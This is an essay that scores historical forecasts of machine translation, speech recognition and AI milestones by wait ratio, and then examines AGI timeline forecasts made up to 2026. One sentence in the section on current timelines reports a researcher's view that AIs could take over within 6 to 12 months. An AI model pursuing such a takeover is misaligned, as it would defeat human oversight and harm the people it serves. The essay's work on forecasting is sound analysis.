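| Dostert, 1954 | Useful translation in some areas of several languages | 1957–1959 | 1977 | 4.6–7.7 | S, E |
| Clarke, 1962 | Translating machines | 1970 | 1997–2006 | 4.4–5.5 | S |
| Clarke, 1962 | Artificial intelligence | 2000 | 2022 | 1.6 | S |
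| RAND panel, 1964 | Translating machines | 1972 | 1997–2006 | 4.1–5.3 | G |
| RAND panel, 1964 | IQ test score above 150 | 1990 | 2024 | 2.3 | M, G |
| Macdonald, 1967 | Freely usable translation | 1971–1972 | 1997–2006 | 6.0–9.8 | S, E |
| Kahn and Wiener, 1967 | Widespread machine translation | 2000 | 1997–2006 | 0.9–1.2 | S |
| Speech study group, 1971 | 1,000 spoken words, artificial grammar | 1976 | 1976 | 1.0 | M, G, S, E |
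| Turn, 1974 | Practical speech to computers | 1977–1979 | 1990–1997 | 3.2–7.7 | S, E |
| Fifth Generation, 1982 | Translation at 90% accuracy | 1992 | 2016–2018 | 3.4–3.6 | M, G, S, E |
| Eurotra, 1982 | Translation between all official languages | 1988 | 2013 | 5.2 | G, S, E |
| Kuhlen's survey, 1983 | Automatic translation in routine use | 2006 | 1997–2006 | 0.6–1.0 | G, E |
| Kuhlen's survey, 1983 | Speech understanding in routine use | 2006 | 2011 | 1.2 | G, E |
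| Kuhlen's survey, 1983 | Programming in natural language | 2001 | 2021 | 2.1 | G, E |
| Strategic Computing, 1983 | 10,000 spoken words understood in an office | 1993 | 2011 | 2.8 | M, G, S, E |
| Lenat, 1984 | Program that learns mostly by reading | About 1995 | 2019–2023 | 3.2–3.5 | S, E |
| Kurzweil, 1990 | Translating telephones | 2000–2005 | 2011–2015 | 1.4–2.5 | S, E, T |
| Gates, 1997 | Speech as a standard way to use computers | 2007 | 2011 | 1.4 | S, E |
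| Kurzweil, 1999 | People dictate most text | 2009 | Not by 2026 | More than 2.7 | S, E, T |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Turing test, scored at five minutes | 2029 | 2025 | 0.9 | S, E, T |
| GALE, 2005 | Arabic and Chinese translation at about 95% accuracy | 2010 | 2016–2018 | 2.2–2.6 | M, G, S, E |
| Gates, 2008 | More searches by speech than by typing | 2013 | Not by 2026 | More than 3.6 | M, S, E |
| Researchers, 2016 | Six language milestones | 2021–2026 | 2018–2024 | 0.3–1.2 | G, E |
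| Researchers, 2016 | Telephone banking | 2022 | Not shown by 2026 | More than 1.7 | G, E |
| Hypermind, 2021 | Best MMLU score | June 2022 | Score well above forecast | Too late | M, G |
| Researchers, 2022 | Essays and question answering | 2025–2032 | 2022–2024 | 0.4 or less | G, E |
| Steinhardt, 2022 | Best MMLU score | June 2023 | Score somewhat above forecast | Slightly too late | M, E, T |
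| Bar-Hillel, 1951 | No accurate automatic translation | "Foreseeable future" | 2024–2025 | Right | E |
| Turing, 1952 | No imitation game with all questions allowed | To 2052 | 2025, disputed | Refuted | E |
| Bar-Hillel, 1960 | No professional-level automatic translation | For ever | 2024–2025, disputed | Refuted | E |
| ALPAC, 1966 | No translation for general use | "Immediate prospect" | 1997–2006 | Right | G, E |
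| Pierce, 1969 | No general speech recognition | Until "far away" | 1997–2017 | Right | E |
| Speech study group, 1971 | No 10,000-word understanding by telephone | To 1973 | Not by then | Right | M, G, S, E |
| LeCun, 2022 | No text-trained model learns what a pushed table does | For ever | About 2023 | Refuted | S, E |
| Marcus, 2024–2025 | No system solves more than four of ten hard tasks | To end of 2025 | Not by then | Right | M, S, E |

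Assigning the letters involves some judgement. Clarke gets an S because he was selling a book, and Gates gets an E because his company worked on speech recognition. The comparisons below use only the 23 dated forecasts made before 2016, because later ones erred in a different direction. Of these 23, 19 gave dates that were too early. Where a row gives a range of ratios, the medians use the midpoint of the range.

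### Length of the forecast wait

Fifteen of the 23 forecasts were for dates no more than 15 years ahead, and their median wait ratio is at least 3.5. The other eight were for dates further ahead, and their median is about 1.3. Six of the 23 pass Mullins's 30% rule on at least one outcome date, and only one of those six, the 1971 speech target, was for a date no more than 15 years ahead.

Part of the difference comes from measuring error as a share of the predicted wait. A ten-year error is 100% of a ten-year wait but only 20% of a 50-year wait. Under the 30% rule, Turing could be off by 15 years in either direction, while Dostert could be off by little more than one. The gap is narrower when measured in years, where the median error was at least 18 for short waits and about 12 for long ones. Most of these abilities also reached the public after 1997, so anyone who guessed a date around 2000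 would have done fairly well.

Studies of technology forecasts in general do not find that longer-range forecasts are more accurate. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine attributes of past forecasts and found that only the forecasting method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy, with shorter horizons doing better. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) gives the sample as 310 verified forecasts and reports that an extension with 1,055 also favoured short horizons. But when Mullins looked only at horizons of ten years or more, length made almost no difference. The success rate was 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that.

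Bias probably explains the disagreement. The forecasts in Fye and colleagues' study were as likely to be too late as too early, so forecasting further ahead mainly added uncertainty. Most of the language forecasters predicted dates that were too early, so naming a later date corrected some of that bias.

Forecasts that machines would not understand natural language also reflect this slow progress. The five correct ones covered a limited period or said only that the ability was far off. The three that proved wrong ruled it out for a century or forever. A forecast that covers a longer period has more time to be proved wrong, so this difference is weak evidence that the cautious sceptics reasoned better.

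### A measurable criterion

Seven of the 23 forecasts name a number or pass mark, and their median wait ratio is 2.4. The median for the other 16 is between 2.4 and 2.7, so a measurable criterion made almost no difference to the ratio.

The best evidence that checkable forecasts are more accurate comes from the American speech programme of the 1970s. The study group set numerical conditions and Harpy met them on time, while Turn's looser forecast that the same programme would make speech recognition practical was too early by a factor of three or more. But the numbers helped mainly because they described an easier task than the one Turn had in mind. Gates's 2008 forecast that people would speak more searches than they typed was equally checkable, and it was badly wrong.

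A vague criterion makes the score unreliable. Gates's 1997 forecast that speech would become a "standard" way to use computers has a ratio of 1.4 if Siri's launch counts as fulfilling it. But Hannun (2021) says in *The History of Speech Recognition to the Year 2030* that most people rarely used speech recognition before 2010 and that many used it daily by 2020. If "standard" means daily use, the outcome date could be as late as 2020, which would raise the ratio to 2.3.

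Fye and colleagues also recorded how much interpretation each forecast needed. Forecasts from government documents needed more than others but succeeded about as often. A measurable criterion lets people check whether a forecast was right, but there is little sign that it makes forecasters more accurate.

### Groups and individuals

Groups made ten of the 23 forecasts. Their median ratio is about 2.4, compared with at least 2.7 for individuals. The difference is small, and half of the group forecasts are programme plans, which a committee may have negotiated with its funders. The five survey results have a median of 2.1, but three of them come from Kuhlen's survey, whose answer boxes made it hard to name a very wrong date.

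A fairer test compares a group's median with its own members' forecasts. In the 2022 persuasion tournament, the median was much more accurate than the typical participant. Mullins cites the forecasting researcher J. S. Armstrong, who found that forecasts people made together were markedly less accurate than averages of separate opinions. But averaging cannot remove an error that everyone shares, which is why the RAND panel of 1964 and the researchers of 2022 could both be far off, in opposite directions.

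### Something to gain

The 17 forecasts by people who stood to gain have a median ratio of at least 2.8, compared with about 1.8 for the six by people who did not. The difference could mean that money and publicity encourage early dates, but the table cannot separate that effect from the effect of naming a distant date, because five of those six forecasts also had long waits. Among the eight forecasts with long waits, the people with something to gain did slightly better, with a median of about 1.0 compared with 1.4.

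Researchers who need funding may predict short waits because a project that promises results in 40 years will struggle to get money. Dostert and Macdonald, who both worked on the Georgetown translation project, predicted some of the shortest waits in the table, and their forecasts were among the least accurate. But the speech study group also hoped for funding and still told ARPA that its 1973 deadline was impossible.

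AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) separates two sources of optimism in forecasts of human-level AI. People who expect it early are more likely to publish their forecasts, which the paper estimates makes public statements more optimistic than survey answers by less than a decade. People who are optimistic about AI are also more likely to enter the field, which it estimates shifts median forecasts by about two decades. If these estimates are right, who becomes a specialist affects forecasts more than what a specialist has to gain from a particular statement.

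### Expertise in the subject

The median ratio is about 2.6 for forecasters with relevant expertise and 2.3 for the others. The comparison includes only five forecasts by non-experts, so the difference means very little. Individual cases are also mixed. ALPAC's members, who knew the subject, did much better than RAND's science panel, but Macdonald, who directed a translation project, did worse than the panel.

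#### A mistake in a spreadsheet

The most often cited finding on this question, Armstrong and Sotala's conclusion that experts' forecasts of human-level AI were indistinguishable from other people's, is wrong. They reported that 21 of 62 expert forecasts (34%) and 13 of 33 non-expert forecasts (39%) fell 16 to 25 years ahead.

AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that Armstrong and Sotala's published data had no column for who was an expert. To separate experts from non-experts, they had apparently used a column headed "expert authority", which recorded how someone had arrived at a forecast. It marked both experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on experts. As a result, Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the *Life* article about Shakey, was counted as an expert, and the AI researcher Marcus Hutter was counted as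 a non-expert. Kurzweil and I. J. Good each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accept that they made the mistake.

Regrouping the forecasts by occupation gives a different picture:

| Forecasters | Dates 10–25 years ahead | Dates more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on artificial general intelligence | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
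| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups are small, but they clearly differ. People trying to build a general intelligence expected it soonest, which would make sense if optimists choose that work. The table cannot show who was right, because nearly all the predicted dates were still in the future when the database was compiled. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, still repeated the original finding. It also noted that nobody has evidence on whether knowledge of AI or skill at forecasting matters more for predicting general AI.

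#### Tetlock's experiments

The psychologist Philip Tetlock designed a much better test of expertise, although it concerned politics and economics. He asked specialists about two countries in their own field and two outside it. For most questions, the specialists gave a probability for each of three possible futures, such as growth speeding up, slowing down or staying about the same.

According to scores reproduced by Open Philanthropy, the probabilities stated in forecasts one or two years ahead differed from actual frequencies by about 15 percentage points, both for experts on the country and for non-experts. For longer forecasts, mostly three to five years ahead, the gap was about 16 points for experts and 14 for non-experts. Experts were slightly better at telling which events were more likely. Their short-range forecasts accounted for about 16% of the variation in outcomes, compared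 with 14% for non-experts. At longer range, both groups' forecasts accounted for about 13%.

Tetlock later found that some people do forecast better than others. In his Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, ordinary participants were no better than chance at picking the more likely of two outcomes about a year before a question closed. The best performers, called superforecasters, did substantially better than chance and were about as accurate a year ahead as four months ahead. But most of the project's forecasts looked only one to six months ahead, while most of the older predictions in the table above looked ahead ten years or more. In the 2022 tournament, specialists beat superforecasters on language tests but not overall.

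Armstrong and Sotala suggest why expertise might help with some forecasts and not others. Drawing on earlier research, they list conditions in which experts tend to do well, including repeated tasks, quick feedback and problems that can be broken into parts. Someone who forecasts a test score every year gets feedback within months, whereas Dostert had to wait years to learn that he was wrong. Few people make several 20-year forecasts and learn from the results.

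#### Luu's comparison

In *Futurist predictions*, the software engineer Dan Luu argues that deep knowledge matters in forecasting. Luu started with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and scored those who had made enough checkable forecasts. Their accuracy was very low, at 7% for Kurzweil, 3% for the physicist Michio Kaku and 10% for the business writer Patrick Dixon. Luu thought they knew their subjects only superficially, applied one or two big ideas to everything, and rarely examined their past mistakes.

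Luu then looked at people known for better forecasts. The programmer Steve Yegge got about half of his nine forecasts right. The economist Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of his settled bets, but mainly by betting against people who made rash claims, so his method would rarely have predicted a big change before it was obvious. Luu also admired memos from the 1990s in which Microsoft's leaders foresaw how important web browsers would become.

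The comparison is suggestive, but Luu chose the accurate forecasters from memory after finding none on the original list. Others with the same knowledge and habits may have been wrong and been forgotten. The Microsoft memos also gave no dates. When Gates gave dates for speech, in 1997 and 2008, he was too early both times, so knowing an industry well may help more in predicting what will happen than when.

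Luu's grading is also strict. The volunteers who checked Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 were much more generous, although they used a different list and gave partial credit. Cold Takes, a blog that reviewed forecasts by Clarke and the writer Isaac Asimov, is less harsh on futurists and notes that no clear numerical standard exists for a good record.

### Trends and judgement

Kurzweil made all three of the forecasts before 2016 that relied mainly on trends, so the table cannot separate the effect of the method from the effect of the forecaster. Outside studies are more useful for comparing methods. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts from quantitative methods were the most accurate about timing, while forecasts based on expert opinion described more events that happened. This suggests that expert opinion is better for predicting whether something will happen and trends are better for predicting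 when.

Mullins's later study found a success rate of 48% for forecasts from quantitative trends and 16% for expert opinion, but the two groups of forecasts differed in subject as much as in method. Nearly all of the expert forecasts came from the 1964 RAND survey, which asked panels about inventions that did not exist. Most of the trend forecasts came from a NASA report on space and a United Nations report on the growth of cities. City populations change gradually, and people had counted them for decades.

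A forecast's accuracy does seem to depend on its subject. Albright found in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002) that Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computers and communications were much more accurate than the rest of their list. Fye and colleagues also found computer forecasts more accurate than most, but could not explain why.

Luu's review gives several examples of trends that misled people. Dixon was roughly right that telephone lines would become cheaper, but wrong that homes would therefore have many of them. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and predicted that within ten years it would rise by more than a year every year. By Luu's figures, it was rising at the time by 0.3 years annually worldwide and 0.2 in the United States.

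Armstrong and Sotala suggest that trends should work better for progress that needs only money and hard work, which people predict fairly well, than for progress that needs a new idea. Falling computer prices are mostly the first kind of progress. A forecaster who uses them to predict when machines will converse must also show that no new idea is needed, or that somebody will have it in time. The weakest part of Kurzweil's case was his argument that brain research would supply the new idea.

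### Right date, wrong method

Kuhlen's specialists expected automatic translation in about 2006, and Kurzweil expected a machine to pass the Turing test by 2029. Their dates look good, but the specialists expected translation to rely on hand-built knowledge of language, and Kurzweil expected the machine to rely on a model of the brain. *The Revolution Yet to Happen* quotes an older forecast by an engineer named Olson, from a 1962 collection of predictions for the next 50 years. He had no doubt that companies would sell machines that turned speech into text or into another language, "because all significant steps have been made". Both kinds of product reached the public by about 2012, but the statistical methods and neural networks behind them had not yet been developed in 1962.

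A forecaster who expects the wrong method may still get the date right by more than luck. Luu reports the physicist Gerard O'Neill's argument that people could have predicted the car before anyone invented the petrol engine, because steam would also have worked. If several methods lead to the same result, a forecaster can be right about the date without knowing which one will succeed. This defence seems to fit translation poorly, because the hand-built method that the specialists were counting on never produced a general translator.

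One way to tell luck from skill is to check a forecasting method's other predictions. Kurzweil's method also implied that affordable computers would be much faster by 2019, and that forecast failed. His date for the Turing test therefore deserves less weight than if his hardware forecasts had also come true.

### Right about the method, wrong about the date

Bar-Hillel, Dreyfus and Pierce were largely right about the methods of their day. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes Dreyfus's criticism and Kurzweil's dates among its five case studies, and first classifies each prediction by type. This is a useful precaution, because a criticism of a method is a forecast only if the critic also claims that nobody will find a better method in time.

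An example with invented numbers illustrates how much the added claim matters. Suppose a sceptic is certain that the current method will fail, and each year there is a 3% chance that someone finds one that works. The chance that nobody has found one is 0.97¹⁰, or 74%, after ten years and 22% after 50 years. The sceptic's criticism therefore supports saying "not in the next ten years" but not "never". Roughly speaking, ALPAC made the first kind of claim, and Bar-Hillel made the second in 1960.

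Optimists can make the opposite mistake of assuming that once a critic's favourite example stops being a problem, the remaining problems will soon go too. Marcus's correct forecast about GPT-4 showed that those problems can persist.

### One change that settles many questions

The researchers surveyed in 2016 scored 0.21 on their ten-year language forecasts. That score depends heavily on when chatbots based on language models arrived. If they had arrived only after mid-2026, machines would have missed the milestones for essays and for the three kinds of question answering. The penalty for simple questions would have risen from 0.01 to 0.81, and the penalty for essays from 0.12 to 0.42. The penalties for the other two kinds of question answering would have stayed at 0.25, because the researchers had given those milestones a 50% chance. The average over all 11 milestones would have been 0.31,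 worse than always saying 50%.

The researchers' good score on several milestones mostly reflects one correct guess about one development, and they would have been just as skilful had that guess been wrong. Similarly, the researchers of 2022 missed several dates because they did not foresee how soon that development would come.

### How many independent cases there are

Four technical changes settled 22 of the 28 dated rows. Statistical translation on the web and in government offices settled six, voice assistants and translation apps on phones four, neural translation two, and large language models ten. If outcomes that share a cause have a correlation of 0.5, those 22 rows count as between six and seven independent ones under the formula given earlier. With a correlation of 0.8, they count as fewer than five. Adding the remaining six rows brings the total to 11 or 12. Those six are not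 fully independent either, because Kurzweil's dictation forecast and Gates's search forecast both failed when people kept typing, so ten is a reasonable estimate of the number of independent rows.

Ten cases are too few to test six features properly. If none of the features had an effect and each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 26%. The features also overlap, so a difference that seems to come from one may come from another. The small differences for expertise, measurable criteria and group forecasts therefore don't justify preferring one forecaster to another. The larger difference for people with something to gain disappears after adjusting for the length of the wait.

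The tendency to expect broad language abilities too soon is much better supported. Before 2016, 14 of the 15 forecasts that predicted a wait of 15 years or less were too early. They covered translation, speech and reading, and came from the United States, Europe and Japan. The pattern also holds for the RAND survey and the government programmes alone, where five of six forecasts were too early, so famous failures do not explain it. The exception was the narrow speech target of 1971.

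Two comparisons are more convincing than the medians because they hold many other things constant. The first is between the speech study group's target and Turn's forecast for the same programme. The second is between Kurzweil's dates for what machines could do and his date for dictation becoming a habit. In both, the predicted date for an ability was much more accurate than the predicted date for its everyday use.

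Outside research reasonably supports two further claims: a group's median forecast usually beats that of its typical member, and measured trends help with timing when progress is steady. The evidence that recent forecasters are too cautious is weaker than the number of surveys and tournaments suggests. The researchers of 2022, the Hypermind forecasters and Steinhardt all underestimated the same rapid improvement in language models, so they count as little more than one case.

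## Using the record to judge current expert timelines

In late 2026, expert forecasts for the arrival of human-level AI ranged from 2027 to 2116. Some of that spread was real disagreement, but some arose because forecasters were predicting different events.

In October 2023, 2,778 people answered the largest survey of AI researchers, AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. Some of them estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2047, assuming science continues without major disruption. A smaller group surveyed a year earlier had put the 50% date at 2060.

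The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. For the April and May 2026 survey, the institute defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system on sale that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

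The 2050 figure is easy to misread because it leaves out the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century. The overall chance of AGI reaches 50% only when the chance conditional on arrival this century reaches 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. Linear interpolation between 2050 and 2065 puts that at about 2058. This estimate is rough because it combines the medians of two separate answers.

The AI Futures Project expects human-level AI much sooner. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development substantially. They define this as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers and no AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

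Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on an estimate by METR that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration is due to AI. From this they calculate that AI alone is multiplying the pace by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

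The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano have also revised their dates, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and Christiano thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz also lists many sceptics. A month earlier, the investor Nathan Benaich ended the predictions in his annual *State of AI Report* with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that Benaich did not define the term. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* found that prediction markets and models based on computing power fall between these early dates and the sceptics' views, with central estimates in the 2030s.

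| Forecasters | Date of forecast | What must exist | Date given |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2047 |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Machines able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2116 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, as most of the panel judges it | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
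| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| Benaich | October 2026 | AGI, undefined | 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI researchers that a company would prefer to the best human ones | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |

### All tasks or all occupations

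The first two rows come from the same survey, but their dates differ by 69 years. AI Impacts asked some researchers about every task and others about every occupation. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that outperform people at every task could presumably do every occupation too, and the second date should be no later than the first. Yet the researchers asked about occupations expected a wait of 93 years from 2023, almost four times the 24 years expected by those asked about tasks.

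*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* explains the gap by saying that full automation of labour also requires economic deployment. This explanation doesn't fit the forecasts, because AI Impacts told both groups of researchers to think about what was feasible, not what employers would adopt.

The two sets of questions also differed in other ways. Only the tasks group was told to assume that science would continue undisrupted. The occupations group began by giving dates for particular jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, and for a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just tried to picture a machine replacing a surgeon may well give a later date for all jobs. "Every task" is more abstract and doesn't bring a particular hard-to-automate job to mind. Nobody has shown which of these differences matters most.

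Neither date is obviously the researchers' real opinion. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) combines the answers to both questions and reports a range, from a 20% chance by 2048 to an 80% chance by 2103. This range also depends on judgement, because each researcher gave only three pairs of years and probabilities, and the analyst has to choose which curve to fit to them and how to combine the curves. But a range of 55 years describes the survey better than 2047 does. A change of wording moves the median by seven decades, so small movements between surveys mean little. The 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys may be a real response to ChatGPT, which came out between them, but it is much smaller than the effect of the wording.

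### How much the old forecasts resemble the new ones

"AGI 2027" is as hard to score as Minsky's claim that a generation would see artificial intelligence "substantially solved". The other current forecasts are much better defined, but the two main ones still leave room for doubt about whether they have come true. LEAP's question depends on a vote, and panellists may disagree about whether a system meets the definition. The AI Futures Project's milestone depends on what a company would prefer in a hypothetical choice, and no company is likely to test this by dismissing all its researchers.

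As in the past, many of the dates come from researchers who build AI, some of whom need investors. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* turned this into a checkable claim and gave it about a 6% chance of coming true. Lifland and colleagues have a different incentive to predict early dates, because they want the industry to pause and an early date makes a pause seem urgent. Sceptics can also have an incentive to predict late dates, since a new institute that studies obstacles to AI has less reason to exist if the obstacles are small.

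Measurement has improved a great deal since Dostert's team demonstrated its system on 60 chosen sentences. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 60,000 evaluations in which experienced workers judged AI output on over 6,000 text-based work tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% of the time by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, models will succeed 88–97% of the time on most such tasks by 2030. Forecasts like this one, which extend a measured trend over a short period, have tended to do well on timing.

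It is also a forecast of something much easier than AGI. The tasks were ones that language models could attempt, and success meant "minimally sufficient quality", which is closer to the useful level than to the professional one. To get from that level to LEAP's definition, a forecaster must still guess how long it takes to go from adequate work to work better than a leading professional's, which took decades in translation.

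The AI Futures Project has had trouble with the same step. Its model originally estimated when AI would automate coding from the length of software tasks that models could complete. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains that nobody knows what task length would be enough, or whether any finite length would. The forecasters therefore added two other measures, how much AI speeds up programmers and how much money it earns. According to Epoch AI, Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, have very different timelines largely because they disagree about what benchmark scores imply about general ability. A forecaster who correctly predicts next year's scores can therefore still be wrong about AGI by decades.

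The most important difference from the past is that forecasters in 2026 are extending the progress of systems that already do paid work. In 1954 nobody had a general translator or knew how to build one. Existing systems have misled people before. Harpy met its target in 1976, but practical dictation was still two decades away. However, Harpy worked on one narrow task, while Mertens and colleagues found improvement across a wide range of tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps on a few. That makes another long delay between meeting a target and practical use less likely for office work, though their study doesn't cover physical work or open-ended research.

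### Too early before 2000, too late after 2016

Forecasters before 2000 mostly named dates that were too early, while those since 2016 have mostly erred in the other direction. Mathematics offers an even more extreme example of a late forecast than language does. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median date for AI solving an open problem on the scale of the Millennium problems, seven famous questions that each carried a million-dollar prize, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. If the solution holds, the wait ratio is about 0.06.

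These patterns don't provide a safe rule for adjusting a forecast, such as tripling or halving the predicted wait, because the direction of the error depended on what happened to the methods. Translation forecasters in the 1950s needed ideas, data and computers that did not arrive for decades. The researchers surveyed in 2022 made their predictions just before the release of a system that settled several of their questions at once. A correction based on one situation works only if the next situation resembles it, and the forecaster can't tell beforehand whether it will.

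Different groups also err in different directions at the same time. Todd found that over the 18 months to October 2026, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Events they predicted within six months took between six and 18 months, a wait ratio between 1 and 3. Todd took part in the debate he is scoring, but he includes his own misses. In 2025 he expected AI to score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It reached 94% by September 2026.

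The AI Futures Project has tried correcting its own forecasts from its record. In its 2025 scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. Early in 2026, the group calculated that at 65% of the scenario's pace, the rate it had measured, this transition would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. By November, the group estimated that AI was already speeding up research as much as the scenario had projected for five months later. If METR's estimate is right, the careful correction proved within ten months to have moved the forecast in the wrong direction. METR said it would not be surprised by any figure between 1.3 and 3 times the historical rate, so the November forecast may also need correcting.

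Individual forecasters' histories show how unstable these dates are. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives Lifland's median for AGI as 2031 in April 2025, 2033 in July and 2035 in November. A year later he was among those who gave roughly even odds of something similar before 2028. AI Futures Project puts Daniel Kokotajlo's median at around 2070 in 2018 and about 2030 by the end of 2020. The 2018 figure is inferred from a single probability he gave. Updating on new evidence is good practice, but when a median can move seven years in one direction within twelve months, readers should assume it can move as far again.

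### A worked adjustment

The LEAP experts' median of 2050 is a good date to try adjusting, because it has a clear definition and a recent starting point. The forecast wait is 24 years. If the wait ratio turns out to be *r*, the outcome date will be

2026 + 24*r*.

The table takes *r* from different groups of past forecasts.

| Past forecasts used | Wait ratio | Adjusted date |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2016, waits of 15 years or less | At least 3.5 (median) | 2110 or later |
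| Before 2016, longer waits | 1.3 (median) | 2057 |
| The same, lowest to highest | 0.8–2.3 | 2045–2081 |
| Clarke on artificial intelligence and RAND on the IQ test | 1.6 and 2.3 | 2064 and 2081 |
| Researchers in 2016, six language milestones | 0.3–1.2 | 2033–2055 |
| Researchers in 2022, questions and essays | 0.2–0.4 | 2031–2036 |
| Researchers in 2024, a great mathematical problem, if the solution holds | 0.06 | 2027 |

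The adjusted dates run from 2027 to beyond 2110, so people can get the answer they want by choosing which cases to use. Using different rows of the table, a sceptic can say that AI forecasts have usually been too early by a factor of three and a half, while an enthusiast can say that the latest survey was too late by a factor of 16.

Some rows deserve less weight than others. The first row's forecasts cover shorter periods than the LEAP forecast. The last two rows include only events that have already happened, which makes recent forecasters look more cautious than they may prove to be. The second and third rows are closest to the LEAP forecast in length, but three of their eight forecasts come from Kuhlen's survey, whose answer boxes kept people from giving dates that were very far off. The Clarke and RAND forecasts are closest in subject because both concern general intelligence, but two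 forecasts are too few to support a conclusion.

Starting from the unconditional median of about 2058 makes the wait 32 years, and a ratio of 1.3 then gives 2068 instead of 2057. Another method is to add the past error in years instead of applying the ratio. The longer forecasts before 2016 had a median error of about 12 years, which moves 2050 to 2062.

On balance, the table supports widening the experts' range more than moving it. The panel's middle half runs from 2039 to 2065. Excluding the first and last rows, which match this forecast worst, the past cases give dates from 2031 to 2081. The panel's median is near the middle of that range, which is about twice as wide as the panel's.

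The same exercise gives two very different dates for the AI Futures Project's Superhuman AI Researcher. Suppose it is due in November 2027, a wait of one year. Multiplying that wait by even the high ratio for short forecasts, 3.5, only postpones it to the spring of 2030. Adding the median error for those forecasts, at least 18 years, postpones it to 2045 or later. Readers therefore can't tell from the record whether a very short timeline is likely to be wrong by a couple of years or a couple of decades. Which is more plausible depends on whether the remaining work is more of the same or needs a new idea, and past wait ratios contain no information about that.

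### When ability and use come apart

These dates are mostly about what machines will be able to do. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that the pace at which AI transforms society will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They call the technology transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. Their example is medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They want people to ask how testing could become faster, not just observe that it is slow.

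The position builds on *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Narayanan and Kapoor. The essay compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal without acting on their own.

Translation is a fair test because machines could do some of it long before most people used them for it. Scientists at Ispra and Oak Ridge were reading raw machine translations by 1964, and the public got a free translator between 1997 and 2006. This apparent lag of 33 to 42 years between ability and use seems to strongly support Kapoor and colleagues.

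Much of that lag, however, came from limits in the technology rather than from habits or institutions. In 1964 hardly anyone outside a laboratory had access to a computer, and there was no web to put a translator on. The output was also far more useful to a physicist who already knew the subject than it would have been to a tourist. By 2006 the machines' abilities were considerably broader.

Later changes took much less time. More than 500 million people were already using Google's translator when the company moved it to neural networks in 2016. They got the better translations as soon as Google switched over their languages, without buying or learning anything. The lag is close to zero when a provider can replace the software behind a service that people already use.

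With dictation, however, Kapoor and colleagues are right that people set the pace of adoption. Continuous dictation has been on sale since 1997. By 2022 at the latest, it was as accurate as a professional transcriber on clear recordings, yet most people still type. The technology doesn't explain a delay of almost 30 years for an office worker with a quiet room and a good microphone.

Interpreting in courts and international meetings can't be counted as another case of slow adoption by institutions until a machine meets the standard for human interpreters. The World Health Organization tried one in 2025 and found that it failed that standard almost every time.

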